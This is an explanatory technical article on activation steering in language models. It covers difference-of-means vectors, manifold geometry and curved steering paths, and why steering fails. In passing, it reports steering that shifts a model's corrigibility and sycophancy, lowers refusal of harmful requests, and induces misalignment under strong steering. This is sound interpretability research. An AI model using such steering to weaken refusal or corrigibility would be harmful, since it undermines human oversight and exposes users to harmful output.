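# Steering and probing language models along curved paths in activation space

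## What adding a vector to activations does, and what it means to leave the manifold

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. An experimenter takes the numbers the model has computed partway through its work, adds a fixed list of numbers to them, and lets the computation continue from the altered values. The usual version treats the space of those numbers as flat, so that a push in a given direction means the same thing wherever it starts. Several groups of researchers now dispute this. They think the values a model produces on ordinary text lie near curved surfaces, that a straight push can move them off those surfaces, and that this causes some of the trouble people have had with steering.

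### Layers and activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

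An activation here is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this vector has 1,600 entries, so each activation is a point in 1,600-dimensional space. Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it, so a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 13 stays in the sum that every later layer works from.

### The steering vector

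Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They subtracted the model's activation on "Hate" from its activation on "Love" at a chosen layer, scaled the difference, and added it to the activations of a new prompt. The unmodified model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the steered model continued it with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

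One pair of prompts is a noisy basis, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, and only the answer letter at the end differs: one letter matches the behaviour of interest, the other its opposite. Write $a(p, c_+)$ and $a(p, c_-)$ for the activations at the answer letter. The steering vector is then

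$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\big[a(p,c_+) - a(p,c_-)\big] = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the two groups. Whatever the question itself contributes cancels within each pair. What remains is everything that differs between the groups on average, wanted or not. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the activations at this position always separated by whether the letter was "A" or "B", and they began to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way through the layers.

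Steering replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The steering strength $\alpha$ sets how far the activation moves, and a negative value reverses the direction. When $v$ is the unscaled difference between the two group averages, $\alpha = 1$ moves the activation by the distance between them. Some papers, including *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026), first scale $v$ to length one, so the size of $\alpha$ is the distance moved. Strengths are therefore not comparable across the two conventions.

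Panickssery and colleagues measured how much probability the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, with no system prompt, gave to the "corrigible" answer, the one that accepts correction or modification by humans. Averaged over 50 held-out questions, it was 0.45 at strength −1, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 at +1. For sycophancy, steering in either direction lowered the probability, from 0.63 without steering to 0.56 at −1 and 0.60 at +1. At larger strengths the quality of free-form text fell, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers, so they kept to a narrow range. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) treats the choice of the steering strength $\alpha$ as this trade-off between the effect on the target and the distortion of the model's next-token predictions.

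A second form of linear steering, interpolation, picks two points, $h_0$ and $h_1$, and replaces the activation with a point on the line between them, $(1-t)h_0 + t h_1$. This equals $h_0 + t(h_1 - h_0)$, so it matches adding the steering vector $h_1 - h_0$ with strength $t$ only when the activation starts at $h_0$. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, so its result depends on the starting activation, while the result of interpolation does not.

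### Why one direction looks sufficient

The case for using one vector everywhere rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model encodes each high-level concept as one direction in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. It counts 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

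*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) gives the hypothesis a usable form: there is a direction $\hat d$ of length one such that the projection $h \cdot \hat d$ rises steadily with how strongly the property is present. Steering then follows by a line of algebra:

$$(h + \alpha \hat d)\cdot \hat d = h \cdot \hat d + \alpha.$$

Adding $\alpha \hat d$ to an activation $h$ increases its projection onto $\hat d$ by $\alpha$, whatever $h$ was. If a second concept has a direction $\hat e$ at right angles to $\hat d$, the projection onto $\hat e$ does not change. The starting point and the path therefore don't matter, and the experimenter chooses only a direction and a strength. The algebra alone sets no limit on $\alpha$ and doesn't explain why a strength of 20 should ruin the text when a strength of 2 does not.

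How much of this is true depends on the version of the claim. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. They include a recurrent network that encodes a token's position in concentric shells, and transformers that place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues propose that any such claim should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. Their best illustration is a small model trained on Othello moves. Linear classifiers on its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy when trained to separate black pieces from white ones, but 99% when trained to separate "my" pieces from "your" pieces.

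They also separate two claims that papers often conflate, namely that a linear classifier can read a feature off the activations, and that the model's later layers use it in that form. The distinction matters for steering when features lie on a curve. A linear classifier with seven outputs can easily tell apart seven points on a circle, but pushing an activation in one straight direction doesn't move it around the circle. Lee and colleagues list many more papers that take the hypothesis as a working assumption, to justify steering vectors and similar linear tools, than papers that test it.

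### Manifolds, metrics and shortest paths

A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional one in three-dimensional space. The activation manifold is the low-dimensional, possibly curved set near which a model's activations on ordinary text lie. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they fit a curve or surface to a finite sample of activations. For example, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, average the activations for each weekday and fit a smooth curve through the seven averages, or centroids. The curve between the centroids is interpolated and may be wrong. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for ordinary inputs whose activations lie between those for different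 days in Llama 3.1 8B and found none.

The tangent space at a point on a manifold is the flat space that best approximates the manifold near that point. For a circle, it is the line that touches the circle there. For the Earth's surface, it is like a flat map, which can be accurate for a town but not for a hemisphere.

A metric is a rule that assigns a length to each small step, and the rule may differ from place to place. Adding up the lengths of the steps gives the length of a path $\pi(t)$ as $t$ runs from 0 to 1:

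$$L(\pi) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\pi(t)^\top\, G(\pi(t))\, \dot\pi(t)}\; dt$$

Here $\dot\pi(t)$ is the path's velocity and the matrix $G$ is the metric. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under a given metric. If $G$ is the identity matrix everywhere, length is ordinary length and geodesics are straight lines, so linear steering is geodesic steering with the identity metric. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) builds its general framework on this point.

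Other metrics bend the shortest path. Wurgaft and colleagues describe one that depends on density, under which a step of ordinary length $ds$ at the point $h$ has length

$$\frac{ds}{\sqrt{a\,\rho(h) + b}}$$

where $\rho(h)$ is large where natural activations are common and close to zero where they are rare, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Suppose $b = 1$ and $a\rho = 8$ on the manifold. A step there costs a third of what it costs in empty space, so a route along the manifold wins even if it is more than twice as long as the straight line. A pullback metric ignores density and measures a step by how much it changes the model's output. The dispute over linear steering is in large part a dispute over which of these rules suits a language model.

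### What counts as off the manifold

An activation is "off-manifold" when it is far from the activations that the model produces on ordinary text. The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest natural activation, or the average distance to several of them. A second measure finds the few directions in which the nearest neighbours (often 30) spread, treats those directions as the tangent space, and computes how far the steered activation lies outside it. Papers do not always distinguish these two measures. Raval and colleagues, for example, define "tangent space deviation" as an average distance to nearest neighbours.

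Other measures are based on density. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the average, scaled by the standard deviation in each direction, so a short step counts as a long one if natural activations hardly vary in that direction. Ranking points by this distance is the same as ranking them by density when the activations form a bell-shaped cloud. The distance is misleading when they form a ring, because the average lies in the empty centre, which therefore gets a distance of zero.

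Some papers use lighter checks. In a study of how Gemma 3 computes stated confidence, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the direction and length of each altered activation with those of the original, and accepts the intervention if the differences are no larger than those between natural activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) applies a much stricter test, which is whether any prompt could produce the steered activation exactly. Almost no steered activation passes, so the test doesn't help distinguish mild interventions from disruptive ones.

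These measures can rank the same interventions in opposite orders. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added artificial pathways to pretrained models that were inactive on all their test prompts. They then intervened on the activations in several ways, including difference-of-means steering at strengths up to 5. Among the interventions that produced the intended answer, they asked whether distance from natural activations could identify those that had done so through an artificial pathway. Their score is the probability that an intervention that succeeded through an artificial pathway lies farther from natural activations than one that succeeded properly, so 0.5 is chance.

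On a he-or-she pronoun task in GPT-2 small, with newly added units as the pathway, nearest-neighbour distance and tangent-space distance both scored 0.38, meaning that the suspect interventions were closer to the natural activations than the sound ones were. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.69, meaning that the suspect interventions were farther away. On the same task in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 0.21, 0.21 and 0.32, so the suspect interventions were closer by all three measures. A claim that a method "stays on the manifold" is therefore incomplete without the measure, and sometimes the model too.

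### Seven weekdays on a circle

To see when curvature should matter, we can model the seven weekdays as evenly spaced points, in order, on a circle of radius $r$, with neighbours $360°/7 = 51.4°$ apart. This idealisation is roughly consistent with the angles of 44° to 60° that Gupta and colleagues measured between adjacent weekday centroids in Llama 3.1 8B.

For two days separated by an angle $\theta$ on a circle of radius $r$, the straight line between them (the chord) has length $2r\sin(\theta/2)$, and its midpoint lies $r\cos(\theta/2)$ from the centre. The arc between them has length $r\theta$, with $\theta$ in radians. The largest gap is three days, because four days forward is the same as three days back.

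| Days apart | Angle | Midpoint of the straight line, distance from centre | Arc length ÷ chord length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Monday to Tuesday) | 51.4° | 0.90r | 1.03 |
| 2 (Monday to Wednesday) | 102.9° | 0.62r | 1.15 |
| 3 (Monday to Thursday) | 154.3° | 0.22r | 1.38 |

Halfway from Monday to Thursday, a linearly steered activation is close to the centre of the circle, where no weekday lies. It points in a sensible direction, midway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but has less than a quarter of the normal length within the plane of the circle. Halfway from Monday to Tuesday, it has lost a tenth of that length. The last column also shows how strong a density metric must be to make the arc the shorter route. For Monday to Thursday, the metric must weight distance along the chord, on average, at least 1.38 times as heavily as distance along the circle.

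The same vector can also overshoot the circle at other strengths or from other starting days. Let $v$ be the vector from the Monday point to the Thursday point. Adding it to Monday at strength 1 lands exactly on Thursday, but at strength 2 the result is 2.93r from the centre, far outside the circle. If $v$ represented "three days later", adding it to Tuesday at strength 1 would give Friday, but the result is 1.76r from the centre and closest to Thursday. Averaging the "three days later" vectors over all seven starting days does not help, because each day serves once as a start and once as an end, so the average is exactly zero.

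A step of length $s$ along the tangent ends at a distance $\sqrt{r^2+s^2}$ from the centre, which exceeds $r$ by about $s^2/2r$ when $s$ is small. Halving a short step therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. A step of 0.1r ends 0.005r outside the circle, and a step of 0.5r ends 0.12r outside. Adjusting the direction along the way also reduces the error. A single tangent step as long as the arc from Monday to Thursday (2.69r) ends 1.87r outside the circle, while 27 steps of 0.1r, each along the new tangent, end only about 0.13r outside.

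Which path stays closer to natural activations depends on how closeness is measured. If the only natural activations are the seven points, the midpoint of the chord from Monday to Tuesday is 0.434r from its nearest neighbour, and the midpoint of the arc is 0.445r from its own. By nearest-neighbour distance the straight line is slightly better, though only the arc is on the circle.

So curvature matters for moves that are long compared with $r$, and very little for shorter ones. Researchers often express this as the ratio of geodesic length to straight-line length, shown in the last column of the table. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers between personality types, treats the curved and straight methods as equivalent where that ratio is close to 1 and predicts that the curved method will help most where it is high. Between neighbouring weekdays the ratio is 1.03, so following the curve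 gains almost nothing.

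## Steering failures that curved geometry is meant to explain

Whether curved paths are worth using in real models depends on how and why steering in a straight line fails. Researchers have measured four failures: the same vector affects different inputs very differently, some inputs move in the wrong direction, the model's text and abilities get worse as steering strength increases, and behaviours that nobody targeted also change. One explanation is that straight-line steering pushes activations off the activation manifold. There are three competing explanations, and none of them obviously accounts for all four failures.

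### Effects that vary, and inputs that move the wrong way

Early papers on steering vectors mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at each input separately. They took 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a single trait or opinion, and built a difference-of-means vector for each with Panickssery and colleagues' method. They added the vectors to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and at each strength computed

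$$m_{LD} = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

where $y_+$ is the answer that matches the behaviour and $y_-$ is the other one. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities. The "steerability" of an input is the slope of a straight line through its seven values. A negative slope means that pushing towards the behaviour makes the model less inclined to it, which Tan and colleagues call anti-steering.

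In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter marked the matching answer, which should have cancelled the letters out of the vector. But the vector for one corrigibility dataset still worked better when the matching answer was B, and the vector for a self-awareness dataset worked better when it was A. These format biases explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. The datasets that were easy to steer were largely the same in both models (rank correlation 0.77), even though the models differed in size, architecture and training data. Changing the system or user prompt made the vectors somewhat less effective on average, but datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompt usually remained easy to steer.

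*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) examines why steering works better on some datasets than others. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of these datasets, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it at strength 1. About a third of the test inputs moved the wrong way, from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. For each training question, they took the difference between the activations for its two answers and measured its angle to the steering vector. In the six most steerable datasets, these differences pointed in much the same direction as the vector, while in the six least steerable they were scattered, and some were at right angles to it. The activations for the two answers also overlapped more along the steering direction in datasets that steered badly.

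*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) later used "anti-steerable" for the roughly one-quarter of its prompts that hardly respond at ordinary steering strengths, rather than for prompts that move backwards. A strength of 8 almost always shifted those prompts too, but the completions often became incoherent or went off topic.

### Damage that grows with strength

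Coherence can collapse abruptly as steering strength increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added difference-of-means vectors at the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B and collected responses to 313 harmful requests. At strength 1, all 313 responses passed a coherence threshold of 50 out of 100. At strength 3, 63 passed, and at strength 5, only 4. But the damage can also be small. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), steering with the most entangled vectors lowered average fluency only from 4.16 to 3.98 on a five-point scale.

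Steered models don't always lose fluency and ability together. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 0.5% for every steered persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the model's free text was incoherent. But in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, MMLU scores fall as the steering strength for the concept "evil" rises. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one of three steering methods lowered scores on MMLU and two chat benchmarks even at the strength chosen for use.

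*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compares coherence and accuracy across individual responses from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters under feature steering. Accuracy was 30–35% among the least coherent responses and 70–90% among the most coherent. But the correlation across single responses was only about 0.30, so coherence accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation is plausibly weak because a multiple-choice answer needs only one token, whereas in free text each token depends on earlier steered output, so errors can accumulate. A method that protects fluency may therefore do little to preserve ability, and one that protects ability may do little to preserve fluency.

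### Changes nobody asked for

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects across 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed their target behaviour. For each vector, they found the range of strengths at which the text did not degenerate, then generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths in that range. A separate language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

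Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect over the full range of strengths was 0.20–0.25 points, while random directions moved the scores by about 0.007. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

These side effects appeared at steering strengths that left the text intact, and the scores changed almost in proportion to the strength. Ong and colleagues could also predict, in 68–78% of the flagged cases, whether a side effect would raise or lower a behaviour, without steering the model. They did this by passing the vector through a map, learned from unsteered text, of how activations change between layers. Much of what happens to a steered activation at these strengths seems to follow from how the model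 processes ordinary ones.

### The off-manifold account

The fullest statement of the off-manifold explanation comes from Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*. They start from a query $q$ with two prepared answers, $A_p$, which expresses the target concept, and $A_n$, which expresses its opposite. They split the probability of each answer into two factors:

$$P(A_p\mid q) = P(u\mid q)\,P(p_p\mid q), \qquad P(A_n\mid q) = P(u\mid q)\,P(p_n\mid q)$$

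The shared factor $P(u\mid q)$ is "utility", the chance of a usable answer of either kind. The other factors are "preference" and sum to 1. Dividing one equation by the other cancels utility and leaves the preference odds, and adding them gives utility. Xu and colleagues track both as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't. One weakness is that any probability the model gives to a good answer in different words lowers the measured utility, because the sum includes only the two prepared answers.

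Xu and colleagues varied the steering strength $m$ in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, on two personality datasets and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. Preference rose linearly at small strengths, then bent and levelled off. Utility peaked near zero strength and fell on both sides. The curves looked much the same when they changed the model's weights instead of adding a vector.

Their explanation rests on two assumptions. The first is that activations on inputs the model handles well lie on or near a low-dimensional set. The second is that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the farther it lies from that set, and that this decay is the main cause of lost ability. They call the average reliability validity, $D(m)$, and give it the form

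$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m-m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+} \quad\text{for } m \ge 0,$$

with a second set of constants for negative strengths. Here $m_+$ is the strength at which the straight line of steered activations meets the manifold again, $L_+$ sets how far one can push before validity drops, and $p_+$ sets how fast it drops after that. A direction that runs along the manifold has a large $L_+$, and a direction that cuts across it has a small one. The two log-odds are then

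$$\text{preference} = (\omega\cdot h + \alpha m)\,D(m) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta\,D(m) + b'$$

where $\omega$ is the direction the model reads preference from, $h$ is the unsteered activation, and $\alpha$ measures how well the steering vector lines up with $\omega$.

For example, with the made-up constants $m_+ = 0$, $L_+ = 4$, $\alpha = 1$, $\omega\cdot h = 0$ and $b = 0$, preference simplifies to $m\,D(m)$.

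| Strength $m$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, $p_+ = 1/2$ | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Preference, $p_+ = 1/2$ | 0.89 | 1.41 | 1.79 | 1.94 |
| Validity, $p_+ = 1$ | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Preference, $p_+ = 1$ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

With $p_+ = 1/2$, preference levels off at 2 while validity keeps falling, which matches the data. With $p_+ = 1$, preference peaks and then declines, so steering harder past the peak weakens the behaviour.

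The curves fit very well, with $R^2$, the share of variation that a fitted curve accounts for, above 0.95 in most settings for preference and typically above 0.97 for utility. I would be careful about what this establishes, because the preference formula has nine adjustable constants, counting both signs of $m$, and the curve it fits is smooth.

Other explanations would probably fit a plateau and a decline as well. Xu and colleagues infer validity from the shape of the curves, and their main experiments do not measure how far a steered activation lies from natural ones. The formula also allows a nonzero $m_+$, which makes a steered activation more valid than the unsteered one. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that validity only falls as the strength grows.

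If loss of validity causes anti-steering, the inputs that move the wrong way should be those that already showed the behaviour, and they should do so only past some strength. Suppose, still with $p_+ = 1/2$, that an input already leans strongly towards the behaviour, with $\omega\cdot h = 4$. In the model, its preference rises from 4 without steering to 4.47 at strength 1, then falls to 3.58 at strength 4, because the loss of validity shrinks the preference it started with. The preference of an input that starts at −4 only rises. Per-input data could test this prediction.

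The formula does not involve curvature. A straight push also leaves a flat sheet if any part of the push points out of the sheet, but projecting the vector onto the sheet fixes this. The case for curved paths therefore also depends on the claim that no flat sheet describes the activations well over the distance of the move.

### A direction that misses the target

A simpler explanation is that the steering vector points the wrong way for many inputs. Write $d_i$ for the activation difference of training question $i$, so that the steering vector $v$ is the average of the $d_i$. If the effect on each question is proportional to the overlap $v\cdot d_i$, the average effect is

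$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i v\cdot d_i = v\cdot v = \|v\|^2,$$

which is always positive, however many of the individual overlaps are negative. Vectors that work on average and fail on a third of inputs are what one would expect from scattered differences.

Too little data is not the main cause of steering failures in Braun and colleagues' experiments. With 200 to 500 training questions, vectors from different random samples had cosine similarity above 0.99, so they pointed in almost the same direction. With 5 to 30 questions, the directions varied widely. Rephrasing the training prompts changed the direction far more than changing the sample did. Seven phrasings gave vectors with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet all seven steered about equally well and did well or badly on the same datasets.

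It is unclear what causes the scatter. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) takes it as a sign that one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. The weekday circle is the extreme case, where the "three days later" differences average to exactly zero. But a dataset that mixes several unrelated behaviours would also produce scatter, without any curve. If a curve is the cause, the differences should change gradually between neighbouring activations.

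Some of the strongest evidence for this account comes from Xu and colleagues' own results, which compare difference-of-means vectors with vectors trained to raise the probability of the desired answers. On the psychopathy dataset, Gemma 2 9B scored 50% without steering, 53% with the difference-of-means vector and 97–99% with the trained vectors. On AxBench, the combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency (out of 2) was 0.50 without steering, 1.06 with the difference-of-means vector and 1.65 with the best trained vector. The trained vectors are also fixed, and their training doesn't use a manifold, so much of the apparent limit of straight-line steering may come from computing the vector by averaging.

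### Overlap with other features

If a second concept has a direction at an angle to the steering direction, steering changes it too. A cosine similarity of 0.3 is enough for a push of length 10 to move the activation by 3 along the other concept's direction. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the total of such changes as collateral damage. For an activation $h$, its steered version $x$ and other feature directions $f$, it is

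$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f\cdot(x-h))^2\big] = (x-h)^\top\,\Sigma\,(x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[f f^\top\big].$$

Nobody has a list of all the features, so $\Sigma$ is replaced with the average of $hh^\top$ over ordinary text. Moving along a direction in which natural activations are large then carries a large penalty, because the model presumably uses that direction for many things.

This is nearly the opposite of the off-manifold advice. Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of a very similar matrix, so it is larger for moves in directions where natural activations hardly vary. Suppose natural activations average zero along two axes, with a mean square of 9 along one and 1 along the other. A step of length 1 from the average along the wide axis has collateral damage 9 and squared Mahalanobis distance 1/9. Along the narrow axis, both are 1. Minimising collateral damage therefore favours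 the narrow axis, while minimising Mahalanobis distance favours the wide one.

In Qwen2.5-14B, collateral damage and accuracy had a correlation below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But each data point is a steering method at one strength, and almost anything that grows with strength would correlate with accuracy in this way. A better test compares the method that Nguyen and colleagues built on the idea with a plain rotation. Their method finds the activation that reaches a chosen alignment with the target direction, keeps its original length and does the least collateral damage. The rotation stops at the same alignment but treats all directions as equally damaging. Across four models, the average accuracy of the two methods differed by at most 0.33 percentage points, with the new method ahead in two models and behind in two, so weighting directions by the damage they cause contributed very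 little.

Overlap between directions doesn't explain the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured either. Overlap is symmetric, so if thoroughness overlaps with disclosing uncertainty, steering towards each one should affect the other with the same sign. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure made it less thorough. The effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of the pairs where steering each behavior significantly affected the other. The researchers' best similarity measure explained 23% of the variation in side effects.

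### Directions to which the model is too sensitive

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, blame a small part of the steering vector itself. They choose a target token that signals the behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and define a loss as the negative log-probability of that token at the first generated position. They then compute the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the steering vector:

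$$H = \nabla_v^2\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log p(y \mid x;\, h + \alpha v)\big]$$

An eigenvector of this matrix with a large eigenvalue is a direction along which the loss curves strongly as the steering vector changes. They call these directions sharp and those with eigenvalues near zero flat. As a remedy, they subtract the steering vector's components along the 15 sharpest directions.

The subtraction barely changes the vector. The sharp part makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of 1–5% of the squared length, so the cosine between the old and new vectors, $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$, is above 0.974, and the length falls by less than 3%. But the upper bound on the curvature of the loss along the vector falls by a factor of 1.7 to 12, with a median of 4.

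Azizi and colleagues tested three models of 7–8 billion parameters on four behaviours at three layers each, 36 conditions in all. Steering with only the sharp part gave anti-steering rates of 53–100%, but random directions gave 60–86% in most conditions. Unlike the measure Tan and colleagues used, theirs counts an input as anti-steered if the steered model gives the target token less probability than an opposing one. An input that strongly favoured the opposing token before steering can therefore count even if steering moved it towards the target. The contrast with flat directions is more informative. The flat part had the lowest anti-steering rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and behaviour, using the best layer for each.

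The results on generated text are stronger. Removing the sharp part improved on the original vector in all 25 conditions tested. A vector meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests had lowered Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, and removing the sharp part raised it to 88–98%. Reversing the vector worked less well, so the wrong sign was not the original's only problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sharp part made up only 2.6% of the vector's squared length but accounted for nearly all of the change in next-token probabilities. However, each vector came from 20 pairs of examples, and Braun and colleagues found that vectors vary widely from sample to sample with datasets of this size. Some of what the removal fixes may be noise that a larger dataset would have averaged out.

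The steering Hessian describes how the probability of a chosen token responds to changes in the steering vector, while the curvature of the activation manifold depends only on where activations lie. The Hessian can therefore be large where natural activations lie on a flat sheet, or small where they lie on a circle, as those for weekdays do. Azizi and colleagues compared the 15 sharpest directions with the 15 directions in which activations vary most and found almost no overlap. The average cosine between the two subspaces was 0.077, about what two random subspaces give. This doesn't show that sharp directions point off the manifold, since 15 directions may capture only part of it.

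There is still a link to curved paths. The Hessian splits into two terms, and the one that usually dominates is

$$\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J\big],$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation and $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities. Apart from the factor $\alpha^2$, this is a pullback metric averaged over inputs. A sharp direction is roughly one in which a short step is long by that metric, so a path that is short under a pullback metric should tend to avoid sharp directions.

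### What each account predicts

| Account | When the damage should appear | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Off the manifold, flat or curved | Once the activation is far from natural ones | Keeping the steered activation near natural ones |
| Off the manifold because of curvature | The same, mainly on long moves | A curved path, where projection onto a flat subspace fails |
| Poor direction | At any strength, on inputs whose own difference points elsewhere | A better fixed vector, or different vectors for different regions |
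| Overlap | From the smallest strengths, in proportion to strength | Removing the component shared with other features |
| Sensitive directions | After tiny changes to the vector | Dropping the sharp component, or measuring steps by the output |

The accounts can all be partly true, and a single method can address several at once. Many curved methods also change the endpoint, because they aim for the centroid of a group of natural activations instead of adding the same vector everywhere. Others keep the activation's length fixed, and changing the length may itself cause damage. If such a method beats plain addition, the reason could be the endpoint, the length or the curve. Comparing straight and curved interpolation between the same two endpoints is cleaner, because only the path differs. Moving a steered activation back towards natural ones tests the off-manifold account without assuming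 any particular curve.

A method that steers less will usually damage the text less, so comparing fluency scores is of little use unless both methods change the target behaviour by the same amount. Trained vectors did much better than difference-of-means vectors in Xu and colleagues' tests, so a curved path that beats only difference-of-means vectors may just be beating a poorly chosen direction.

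## Rotating activations on a sphere

The simplest curved path has a shape chosen in advance rather than fitted to data. Rotation methods assume that an activation's direction carries its meaning, so they change the direction and keep the length fixed. Steering an activation of length 10 moves it along the sphere of radius 10 around the origin, towards a target direction.

The transformer architecture gives some support for rotating activations. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token alone. In Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, RMSNorm comes before each block. It divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries and scales each entry by a learned constant. The division removes the length, so a block computes the same update from $h$ as from $2h$. But the residual stream keeps its length, so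 the same update turns $2h$ only about half as far as it turns $h$.

### Addition and rotation compared

Let $\hat d$ be a target direction of length one and $\theta$ the angle between it and the activation $h$. Adding $\alpha\hat d$ changes the length to

$$\|h + \alpha\hat d\| = \sqrt{\|h\|^2 + 2\alpha\|h\|\cos\theta + \alpha^2},$$

which depends on where the activation started. Rotation follows the great circle, the shortest path on a sphere. If $t$ is the fraction of the angle to cover, the result is

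$$h' = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,h + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\|h\|\,\hat d.$$

At $t=0$ nothing moves. At $t=1$ the activation points exactly along $\hat d$ and has lost everything else it encoded.

For an activation of length 10, adding $\hat d$ at strength 10 and rotating halfway toward $\hat d$ ($t=0.5$) both halve the angle to $\hat d$, so they produce the same direction. The results differ in length, and therefore in the size of the component perpendicular to $\hat d$, which holds everything else the activation encodes.

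| Angle to target, before → after | Length after addition | Other content, before and after addition | Other content after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° → 30° | 17.3 | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| 90° → 45° | 14.1 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 120° → 60° | 10.0 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 150° → 75° | 5.2 | 5.0 | 9.7 |

Addition leaves the other content unchanged and lets the length vary, while rotation keeps the length at 10 by scaling the other content up or down. After RMSNorm, the next block receives the same input either way. With the same target direction, rotation can therefore do better than addition only because it keeps the length fixed or because it rotates each token's activation by a better angle.

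### Angular Steering

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotate activations within one fixed plane. They test this mainly on how readily a chat model declines requests. At each of the two normalisation steps in a layer, they subtract the mean activation on ordinary prompts from the mean on prompts the model should decline, which gives a candidate direction. The candidate most similar to the others on average becomes the first axis, $b_1$. The second axis, $b_2$, is the direction along which the candidates vary most (their first principal component), with its component along $b_1$ removed. They expect this plane to capture how the steered feature shifts from layer to layer and little else.

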